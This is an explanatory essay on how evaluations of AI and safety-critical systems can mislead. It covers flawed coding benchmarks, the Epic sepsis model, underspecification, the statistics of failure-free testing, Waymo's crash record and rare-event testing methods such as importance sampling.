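Two audits by OpenAI show how faults can survive in a benchmark that experts have checked. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model receives a bug description and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies a set of tests it cannot see. OpenAI published these tasks in 2024 after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

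OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent, the hidden tests were too strict. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests required work that the description had not asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests also checked the repair of two others.

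The 59.4 percent flaw rate applies only to the audited tasks, which the auditors chose from those a model had trouble with. Across the whole benchmark, at least 16 percent of tasks, or about 82 of 500, have serious flaws. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, and a model that fixed every bug as described but could not guess the unstated requirements might not have scored much higher.

Some models did meet the unstated requirements, apparently because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a particular new parameter, and the model's written reasoning identified that parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For certain tasks, all three reproduced the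 original fix or exact details of the task description. Leaked answers raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Leaked answers would not help a model work on a company's private code if that code was never in its training data.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Top scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and engineers, reviewing separately, judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

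Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks were too easy because their hidden tests accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks, but the agents found it in only 4.1 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of an 80.3 percent score must come from broken tasks. The exact shares may be inaccurate, because OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and neither audit examined every task closely. But the published examples of leaked fixes and overly strict tests are specific enough for others to check.

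OpenAI uses such scores in release decisions, including those under its safety framework. If extra safeguards apply only above a certain level of ability, a test that rejects correct solutions can make a model appear to need fewer safeguards than it does.

### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known failure of this kind in medicine involved a program already in use at hundreds of US hospitals. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, developed it to warn staff which patients are at risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and is less likely to kill if treated early. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the first version with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

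In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospitalisations. Only about 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

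The gap arose mainly because the two tests measured different things. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports the explanation of Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, given its definition, but he considered the definition of little use to patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the same weakness. A reported success rate of 87 percent fell to 63 percent on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent on data from before anyone had ordered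 a blood culture.

The mix of patients also affected the model's performance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patients arrived, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives the changed mix of patients as a possible cause. Results elsewhere varied widely, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. But Michigan was not the only place where the model did poorly. TechTarget describes a review of independent studies of Epic's tools that found an average AUC of 0.65 for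 the sepsis model.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust with their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent results.

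The results still did not carry over directly from one hospital to another. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one site would need to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At these settings, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. The reported accuracy also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

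*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the second version on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The same predictions had AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three established definitions of sepsis. The choice of patients made an even larger difference. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis, so the model could easily rank many of them correctly. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for admitted patients.

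By August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, Epic counted 95 organisations on the second version and more than 100 still on the first.

### Models with equal test scores

Two models can have the same test score and fail at very different rates in use. The table compares the driverless car from the first example (model A) with an invented alternative (model B).

| | Failures by day | Failures in night rain | Test mix (95/5) | Mix in use (70/30) |
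|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 2% | 0.195% | 0.67% |
| Model B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.195% | 0.17% |

Model A fails about four times as often as model B in the new city, but a developer who sees only the overall test result has no reason to prefer model B.

The same training process can produce both kinds of model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which developers set aside from the same source as the training data. The models may differ only in the random seed, a number that determines, for example, a network's starting values. The held-out test cannot distinguish between them, so chance decides which one the developer gets.

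The researchers trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They then gave the models stress tests, which examine behaviour that held-out data do not. In every field, models with similar held-out scores performed differently on the stress tests. This difference matters because, if the new conditions were merely harder, all the models should have got worse by about the same amount.

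Underspecification therefore differs from a fault in the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Any model that does as well as possible on such data will use the ink, because the ink helps it identify the cancers in the test. Retraining with another random seed would not help, so the developer has to change the data. When the process is underspecified, some of the models it produces may be good, and the developer needs a further test to find them.

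Testers can stress-test a model by reporting results separately for each group of patients or type of weather, which would expose the difference between models A and B. They can also change the conditions, for example by adding noise to images or using a different scanner, or alter one irrelevant detail of an input and check that the answer stays the same. Each method covers only behaviour that someone thought to specify. The experiments predate today's large language models, so they do not show how widely those models would diverge.

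Because of underspecification, stress-test results apply only to the particular trained model that was tested. If engineers retrain a network on the same data with the same code and get the same held-out score, they still have to repeat the stress tests, which adds work to every update.

### Assumptions that nobody can check before release

A developer who has done all this still has to make assumptions about situations that nobody has recorded. The National Academies found in 2025 that nobody can check some assumptions before deployment. This finding applies both to novelty detectors and to the components that detect when a car has left its operational design domain.

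A network trained to tell cars from lorries learns the features that separate the two, and its training does not require it to represent anything else. If a new kind of vehicle differs from familiar ones only in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it exactly as it would an ordinary car, leaving the novelty detector with nothing unusual to detect. More varied training data make this less likely, but nobody can guarantee that the data contain every kind of variation that will matter.

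Engineers can train a detector on more and more kinds of object and extrapolate from the trend in its error rate on held-out objects, but they still have to assume that those objects are representative. Testing whether a system detects that it has left its domain requires a similar assumption, which the Academies consider easier to support because independent teams can specify and collect the test data.

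The weighted sum shows what this means for a testing budget. Let p_new be the share of encounters that involve something truly new and f_new the failure rate in them:

F = (sum over known situations) + p_new × f_new

Suppose tests put the contribution of known situations to the overall failure rate at 0.010 percent, give or take 0.002. The developer guesses that 0.1 percent of encounters will involve something new and that the car will fail in between 5 and 50 percent of them. New situations then contribute between 0.005 and 0.05 percent, and the total lies between 0.013 and 0.062 percent. Running four times as many tests of the known situations would be expensive and would halve their uncertainty to 0.001, but the range for the total would barely narrow, to between 0.014 and 0.061 percent.

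At that point the money would be better spent on testing in a different region, which can turn some new situations into known ones, or on narrowing the operational domain so that the car meets fewer new situations. The Academies also want developers to detect unfamiliar situations in service, collect data on them and retrain the system. This relies partly on detectors whose accuracy nobody could establish beforehand, so people also have to review near misses and complaints that the detectors did not flag.

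Ordinary conditions still need thorough testing despite this finding. In the wet city, known situations alone gave a failure rate of 0.67 percent, more than ten times the highest total failure rate in the last example. That developer should address night rain before objects nobody has seen.

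## How many failure-free tests a safety claim requires

Developers who can recreate the conditions of use must still decide how many tests to run. The car with the flickering detector failed in 0.2 percent of its encounters with pedestrians. It would still pass 100 tests in a row about 82 percent of the time, so 100 passes are weak evidence of safety.

### The basic calculation

The same reasoning gives the number of tests that would be enough. If a system fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses n so that a system with failure rate p would have only a small chance, a, of passing them all:

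(1 − p)^n = a, so n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

n ≈ −ln(a) / p

If the system passes this many tests, the tester can claim with confidence 1 − a that its failure rate is below p. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, a claim at 95 percent confidence requires about 3/p failure-free tests, and a claim at 99 percent confidence requires about 4.6/p.

A reactor protection system, for example, must shut down a nuclear reactor when conditions become dangerous, and engineers call each such occasion a demand. To claim with 99 percent confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, testers must run 4,603 simulated demands without a failure (the exact formula gives 4,602.9).

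*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the formula to driverless cars, counting each mile as a test and each death as a failure. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To claim with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so the equivalent claims require only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

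Some aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit running continuously.

The confidence level affects the required mileage less than the failure rate does. According to Kalra and Paddock, carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to 64 million, while 99 percent would raise it to 422 million. Claiming a death rate ten times lower takes ten times as many miles.

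"95 percent confidence" describes the test, not the probability that the car is safe. If a company tested 100 designs that all had exactly the human death rate, about five would get through 275 million miles without a death. A reader who knew that all 100 had the same death rate would have no reason to think those five were safer than the rest.

### What the calculation assumes

The tests have to represent actual use, for the reasons given in the previous section. Testers may overrepresent rare situations, but only if they correct for this when they calculate the failure rate.

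The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a tester runs 46 accident scenarios 100 times each, and the software always responds to the same input in the same way. The 4,600 passes provide only as much evidence as 46 would. At 99 percent confidence, that supports a claim that the failure rate is below about one in ten.

Failure-free tests also count only for the version of the system that was tested. In principle, an update resets the count to zero, although a developer may be able to argue that some of the earlier evidence still applies.

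The number of tests required also depends on how many failures the tester detects. If the tester's checks catch only half of the failures, a system that fails once in 1,000 demands appears to fail once in 2,000, so the tester needs twice as many demands to support the same claim.

### When a failure occurs during the test

If a system fails once during testing, the tester can still show that its failure rate is below p, but this takes more tests. The number of tests, n, must be large enough that a system with failure rate p would have only a 5 percent chance of failing at most once. For small p, this means solving e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, where m = np is the average number of failures such a system would have in n tests. The solution is m = 4.74, so the tester needs 4.74/p tests, compared with 3.00/p when there are no failures. The table applies this method to the human death rate.

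| Deaths during the test | Average number at the human rate (m) | Miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion |

A tester cannot move down this table as deaths occur and still claim 95 percent confidence. Suppose a tester plans to drive 275 million miles and accept the car if nobody dies. After one death the tester extends the test to 435 million miles, and after a second to 578 million. A car with exactly the human death rate has a 5 percent chance of passing at the first point, a further 2.6 percent at the second and 1.8 percent at the third. The tester would report 95 percent confidence, but the chance of accepting this car has risen from 5 percent to 9.4 percent. With no limit on extensions, the car would be certain to pass eventually.

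Starting again after each failure can be even more misleading. If engineers respond to each death with a repair that does not work and then begin a new run, the car has a 5 percent chance of passing each time. After ten runs, the chance that it has passed at least once is 40 percent.

For this reason testers have to set a stopping rule in advance, which states when the test ends and how many failures they will accept. For example, they could decide to drive 435 million miles and accept at most one death. A rule that allows no deaths is harder for a safe car to pass. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, compared with a 31 percent chance of passing under the 435-million-mile rule.

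### Showing that a car is better than human drivers

Statisticians call the chance that a test recognises a real improvement its power. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a developer would need to show, with reasonable power, that a car has a lower death rate than human drivers. If h is the human rate and r the car's true rate, the formula for 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power is

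n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

The first number comes from the confidence level and the second from the power. For a car whose death rate is 20 percent below that of human drivers, the calculation gives about 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 cars 518 years to drive.

The required mileage is so large because the expected death counts are close together. In 5 billion miles, human driving leads to about 54 deaths on average, and these cars would have about 43. But a count with an average of 43 typically varies by 6 or 7 through chance alone. The difference of 11 is just large enough for 95 percent confidence if the cars' death count matches its average, so the test would show the improvement only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes the remaining 6 billion miles. A smaller improvement takes far more miles to show because the formula divides by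 the square of the difference. For a 5 percent improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this calculation, and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters little for the 20 percent case, which involves about 99 expected deaths, but it is serious for large improvements. For a car with an 80 percent lower death rate, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is too few because even a test with no deaths takes 275 million. An exact calculation gives 578 million miles with at most two deaths.

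Kalra and Paddock also treated the rate for human drivers as known and constant, which made their estimates too low. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that is safer than today's drivers may not be safer than drivers ten years from now. They concluded that test driving alone cannot show, before release, that self-driving cars cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers do.

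### One failure in a billion hours

NASA computer scientists Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software more than 20 years earlier, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli then examined two ways of avoiding such a long test.

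One approach was to extrapolate from the faults that engineers had already repaired. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair but on only 0.08 percent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before, and by this estimate it would take 340,000 years of running to find the 23rd. The estimates for the six programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, so nobody could check within a human lifetime whether the trend continued that far.

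The other was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. The extra versions add little protection if they fail together, as Ariane 5's two inertial units did, and programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. In very reliable software, joint failures can be too rare to show up in a test. If versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will probably show none, and engineers who took this as proof of independence could overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

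Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has an enormous number of chances to fail in a billion hours of flight. If a system receives only one input a month, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the whole test would last about 16 days. They did not count such systems as real-time software, but the exception helps with systems like reactor shutdown, if engineers can simulate demands quickly and realistically.

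In the same year, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considered a wider range of evidence: testing, trends in repairs, calculations from redundant parts, and arguments from good engineering practice. Each could support a claim up to a point, and a combination could support a stronger one, but the result often still fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. The remaining options were to use the system with limited confidence in its safety, not use it, or set a less demanding requirement. Littlewood and Strigini regarded the last as a political decision about acceptable risk.

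Aircraft certifiers had instead required a very low failure rate and then certified software by methods that could not demonstrate it. Some engineers defended this by citing Littlewood and Strigini's own argument. They reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate the failure rate, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration. But a regulator who relies on good practice still has to judge which practices lead to fewer accidents, and Littlewood and Strigini replied that this is also a question about probabilities.

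Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after about twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and kept their main conclusion. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the results of such tests depend more on whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the answers can recognise a wrong one. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of one in 10 million demands, while a proposed British reactor of a newer type needed one in a billion. Demonstrating these with 99 percent confidence would take 46 million failure-free demands for the first and 4.6 billion for the second.

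They were disappointed that the industry had collected so little evidence about its own methods, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They also explained that they had set no fixed limit on how low a failure rate can credibly be claimed, because a few lines of shutdown code and an air traffic control network allow very different kinds of evidence. Other writers had commonly misread them as setting the limit at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

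### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's miles and failures. A researcher who helped develop a later method objected, in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking abundant precautions. Bayesian inference can include those precautions as evidence. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises these probabilities as results arrive. It then gives the probability that the failure rate is below a stated limit.

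Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, and when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's details. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a method that needs much less information. The developer states a goal for the death rate, ε, and the probability, θ, that the car has already met it. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence, so it is called conservative Bayesian inference.

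When nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. With probability θ the car is exactly at its goal, and otherwise it is barely worse than the limit p that the developer wants to claim. A car only slightly over the limit is the kind of bad car most likely to get through the test without a death. After n miles, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence of

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

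Setting this to 95 percent and solving for n gives

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues took the human death rate as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. A developer who is already 90 percent sure of having met the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. A developer who is 50 percent sure needs 273 million, almost the same as in the calculation that ignores prior evidence, and one who is 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

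The required mileage therefore depends on θ, and a developer who starts out 95 percent sure needs no test miles. Zhao and colleagues would accept evidence from simulations and from the verification of safety subsystems, which can be simple enough to check by conventional methods because they only have to bring the car to a safe stop. Such evidence could justify some confidence, but 90 percent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a very strong belief to hold before road testing. A simulator that leaves out an important hazard would also raise θ without making the car safer.

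The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the developer's goal. If the evidence before the test is for a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate, no amount of driving will give confidence in one 1,000 times lower than the human rate. Supporting the aircraft requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours would still take about 750 million hours of testing, or 85,000 years, even with 90 percent prior confidence in a much lower failure rate.

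A death during the test can cancel the whole advantage. Under Zhao and colleagues' theorem and assumptions, a single death raises the requirement for the confident developer from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the least favourable prior now assumes that a car that met its goal is almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car did not meet its goal. The exact figure depends on how close to perfect the method allows a car to be.

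### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo now has enough driverless miles to compare with these calculations. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares these cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
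|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human rates come from police records of passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate because about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

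Waymo had about 3 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58, a difference too large to put down to chance. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of up to about 9, which would still be a reduction of about 85 percent. Waymo also had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

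*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After excluding incidents that a person would not normally report to the police, it counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes overall and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, and the injury figure is close to Waymo's own. By city, they had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

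The institute did its own analysis, but it relied on crash reports that companies file with the government and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Some critics object to the comparison with human drivers. Those drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat the average without beating a sober and attentive driver. Waymo replies that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Waymo's injury rate may also be lower because some of its cars drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports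 that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied, and crashes that deployed them fell by the same 82 percent, so empty cars probably explain little of the difference.

Waymo also combines many software versions and several vehicle generations in the record, because smaller groups would give less certain results. The crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), so the combined figure may understate how well the current cars drive. A bad release could also go unnoticed in the combined figure. If the injury rate had doubled during the last 5 million miles, it would have added only three or four crashes to the total of about 180.

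Waymo does not publish a stopping rule, but its practice is close to one. It publishes its benchmarks and methods first, and runs a comparison only when an earlier power analysis indicates that there are enough miles to detect a difference. It then updates the results as new crash data arrive, which makes it more likely that at least one result will look favourable by chance. This could be a problem for a small improvement but hardly matters for reductions of 82 to 95 percent.

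### Deaths, freeways and the time of release

Waymo considers the mileage too low to compare deaths alone. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo car, apparently none of them Waymo's fault. One person died in San Francisco in a collision involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles, and a motorcyclist died in Arizona after hitting a Waymo in 2025. The third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that the 271.3 million miles cover.

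Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have fallen just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With two deaths, Waymo could claim at 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate of 1.09. The comparison is imprecise because the human figure is from 2013 and includes freeways. Excluding crashes that were not Waymo's fault would improve its result, but a fair comparison would then have to exclude crashes that were not the human driver's fault.

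With three deaths, Waymo would need 711 million miles (see the table above). It adds about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so reaching that total would take more than two years from June 2026, and longer if anyone else died. Driving the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20 percent improvement would take more than 50 years at this pace.

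There are reasons to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's cars do not speed or drive drunk, and crashes causing serious injury or death, counted together, have fallen sharply. When Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But the simulation used crashes that people had caused, so it could not include fatal errors that only a driverless car would make.

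The crash record does not cover freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a comparison. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after three entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the company had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Waymo said the latest construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. A crash record does not count such incidents as failures, although a car among road workers could easily have killed someone.

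Waymo drove nearly all of these miles after release. IIHS dates Waymo's first public driverless service to 2020, in Phoenix, and counted only about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to the end of 2024. About four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles came later, when the service was already open in several cities. The strong evidence about injuries was not available to anyone deciding in 2020 whether the public should ride in these cars. Waymo made that kind of decision then, and still does for each new release, mainly from simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving.

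## Testing rare and dangerous situations more often than they occur

Before release, a developer has to gather evidence from far fewer miles than Waymo has now driven, and nothing dangerous happens in most of those miles. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) simulated 2,000 kilometres of ordinary motorway traffic around each of two automated cars. Neither car crashed, and no other vehicle cut in less than 1.5 seconds ahead of either.

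Testers stage rare, dangerous situations because measuring them through random testing takes too many tests. If an event has probability p, n random tests produce about np events. Chance makes that count vary by about √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). Measuring a 1-in-1,000 event with an error of 1 percent takes 10 million random tests, according to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019). About 9,990,000 of those tests would not produce the event. Measuring a 1-in-10-million event takes a billion tests, even with an error of 10 percent.

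### Scenario catalogues and coverage

A scenario catalogue lists situations that a car should be able to handle, such as another vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each entry is a template with parameters. For a cut-in, the tester might vary the gap between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds. Testing every combination of 20 values for each takes 400 tests. With eight more parameters, such as the curve of the road and the strength of the rain, it would take 20^10, or about 10 trillion. Testers therefore have to choose a small subset and say how much it covers.

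*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) compares several meanings of "coverage". The term can refer to the share of all concrete scenarios that testers have run, the share of scenario types they have run, or how well the scenarios represent the operational design domain. It can also refer to how well the recordings behind a catalogue represent real traffic, but there is little research on this. If a catalogue has 50 types of scenario and a tester runs each type once, with one gap and one speed, the tests cover all of the types but almost none of the parameter values.

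*SCOUT* (2025) uses a more demanding definition of coverage, under which a dataset should include all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Nobody can calculate a percentage on this definition, because the total includes hazards that nobody has thought of. Any percentage that can be calculated depends on how the scenarios are described. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, makes this point about studies that group similar scenarios, where coverage is only as complete as the features recorded. For example, if no feature records what a pedestrian is carrying or pushing, a catalogue can reach 100 percent coverage without including a test with someone pushing a bicycle.

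### Searching for failures

A tester can use the results so far to choose the next test, instead of working through a list. Suppose a car follows another at a fixed speed, the leader brakes hard, and the tester wants to know which gaps between 0 and 64 metres are too short. Trying every metre takes 64 tests. If the tester always picks the middle of the range still in doubt, six tests are enough to find the shortest safe gap to within a metre. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a version for more complicated cases, in which a statistical model predicts where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies and the tester concentrates on conditions near it.

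Other methods train the surrounding vehicles to cause crashes. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated car and rewarded it with 20 points for each crash. In one result, three vehicles boxed the car in until it crashed. Such a crash may reveal little about the car if no driver could have avoided it.

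Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. They counted a crash against the driving system only if a reference driver, a mathematical model of a careful and competent driver prescribed by a UN regulation, would have avoided it. The system was responsible for 88.7 percent of the crashes that their search produced on recorded city traffic, about twice the share for the best rival search method. Two other reference drivers gave 79.7 and 97.1 percent, so the number of failures found also depends on the choice of reference driver.

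These searches find faults but do not measure how often a car would crash in use. Importance sampling can estimate that rate by correcting for the tester's choice of dangerous situations.

### Importance sampling

The tester makes dangerous situations more frequent than they are in traffic, then gives each failure a weight. The weight is the natural probability of the situation divided by its probability in the tests:

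w = p / q

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failures, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every million encounters with other vehicles. If a tester ran 10,000 random encounters, there would be only about a 1 percent chance of seeing a single one. The tester instead sets the simulator to produce the cut-in once in 100 tests. In 10,000 tests there are then 100 cut-ins, and the car crashes in 30 of them. The raw crash rate is 0.3 percent, which is far too high because the tests contained 10,000 times too many cut-ins. Each crash therefore gets a weight of 0.000001 / 0.01, or 1/10,000, and the estimate is

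(30 × 1/10,000) / 10,000 = 0.0000003

or 3 crashes per 10 million natural encounters. Random testing would need about 100 million encounters to produce 30 crashes. A count of 30 typically varies by 5 or 6 through chance, so the estimate has an error of about 18 percent.

The other 9,900 tests contained no cut-in, and each has a weight of about 1.01. If the car had crashed in one of them, the estimate would have risen from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 10,000. Because it crashed in none, the tester can conclude from the formula in the previous section only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 ordinary encounters end in a crash. The figure of 3 in 10 million therefore covers only crashes from this kind of cut-in. To use it as the car's total crash rate, the tester needs other evidence that ordinary encounters are very safe.

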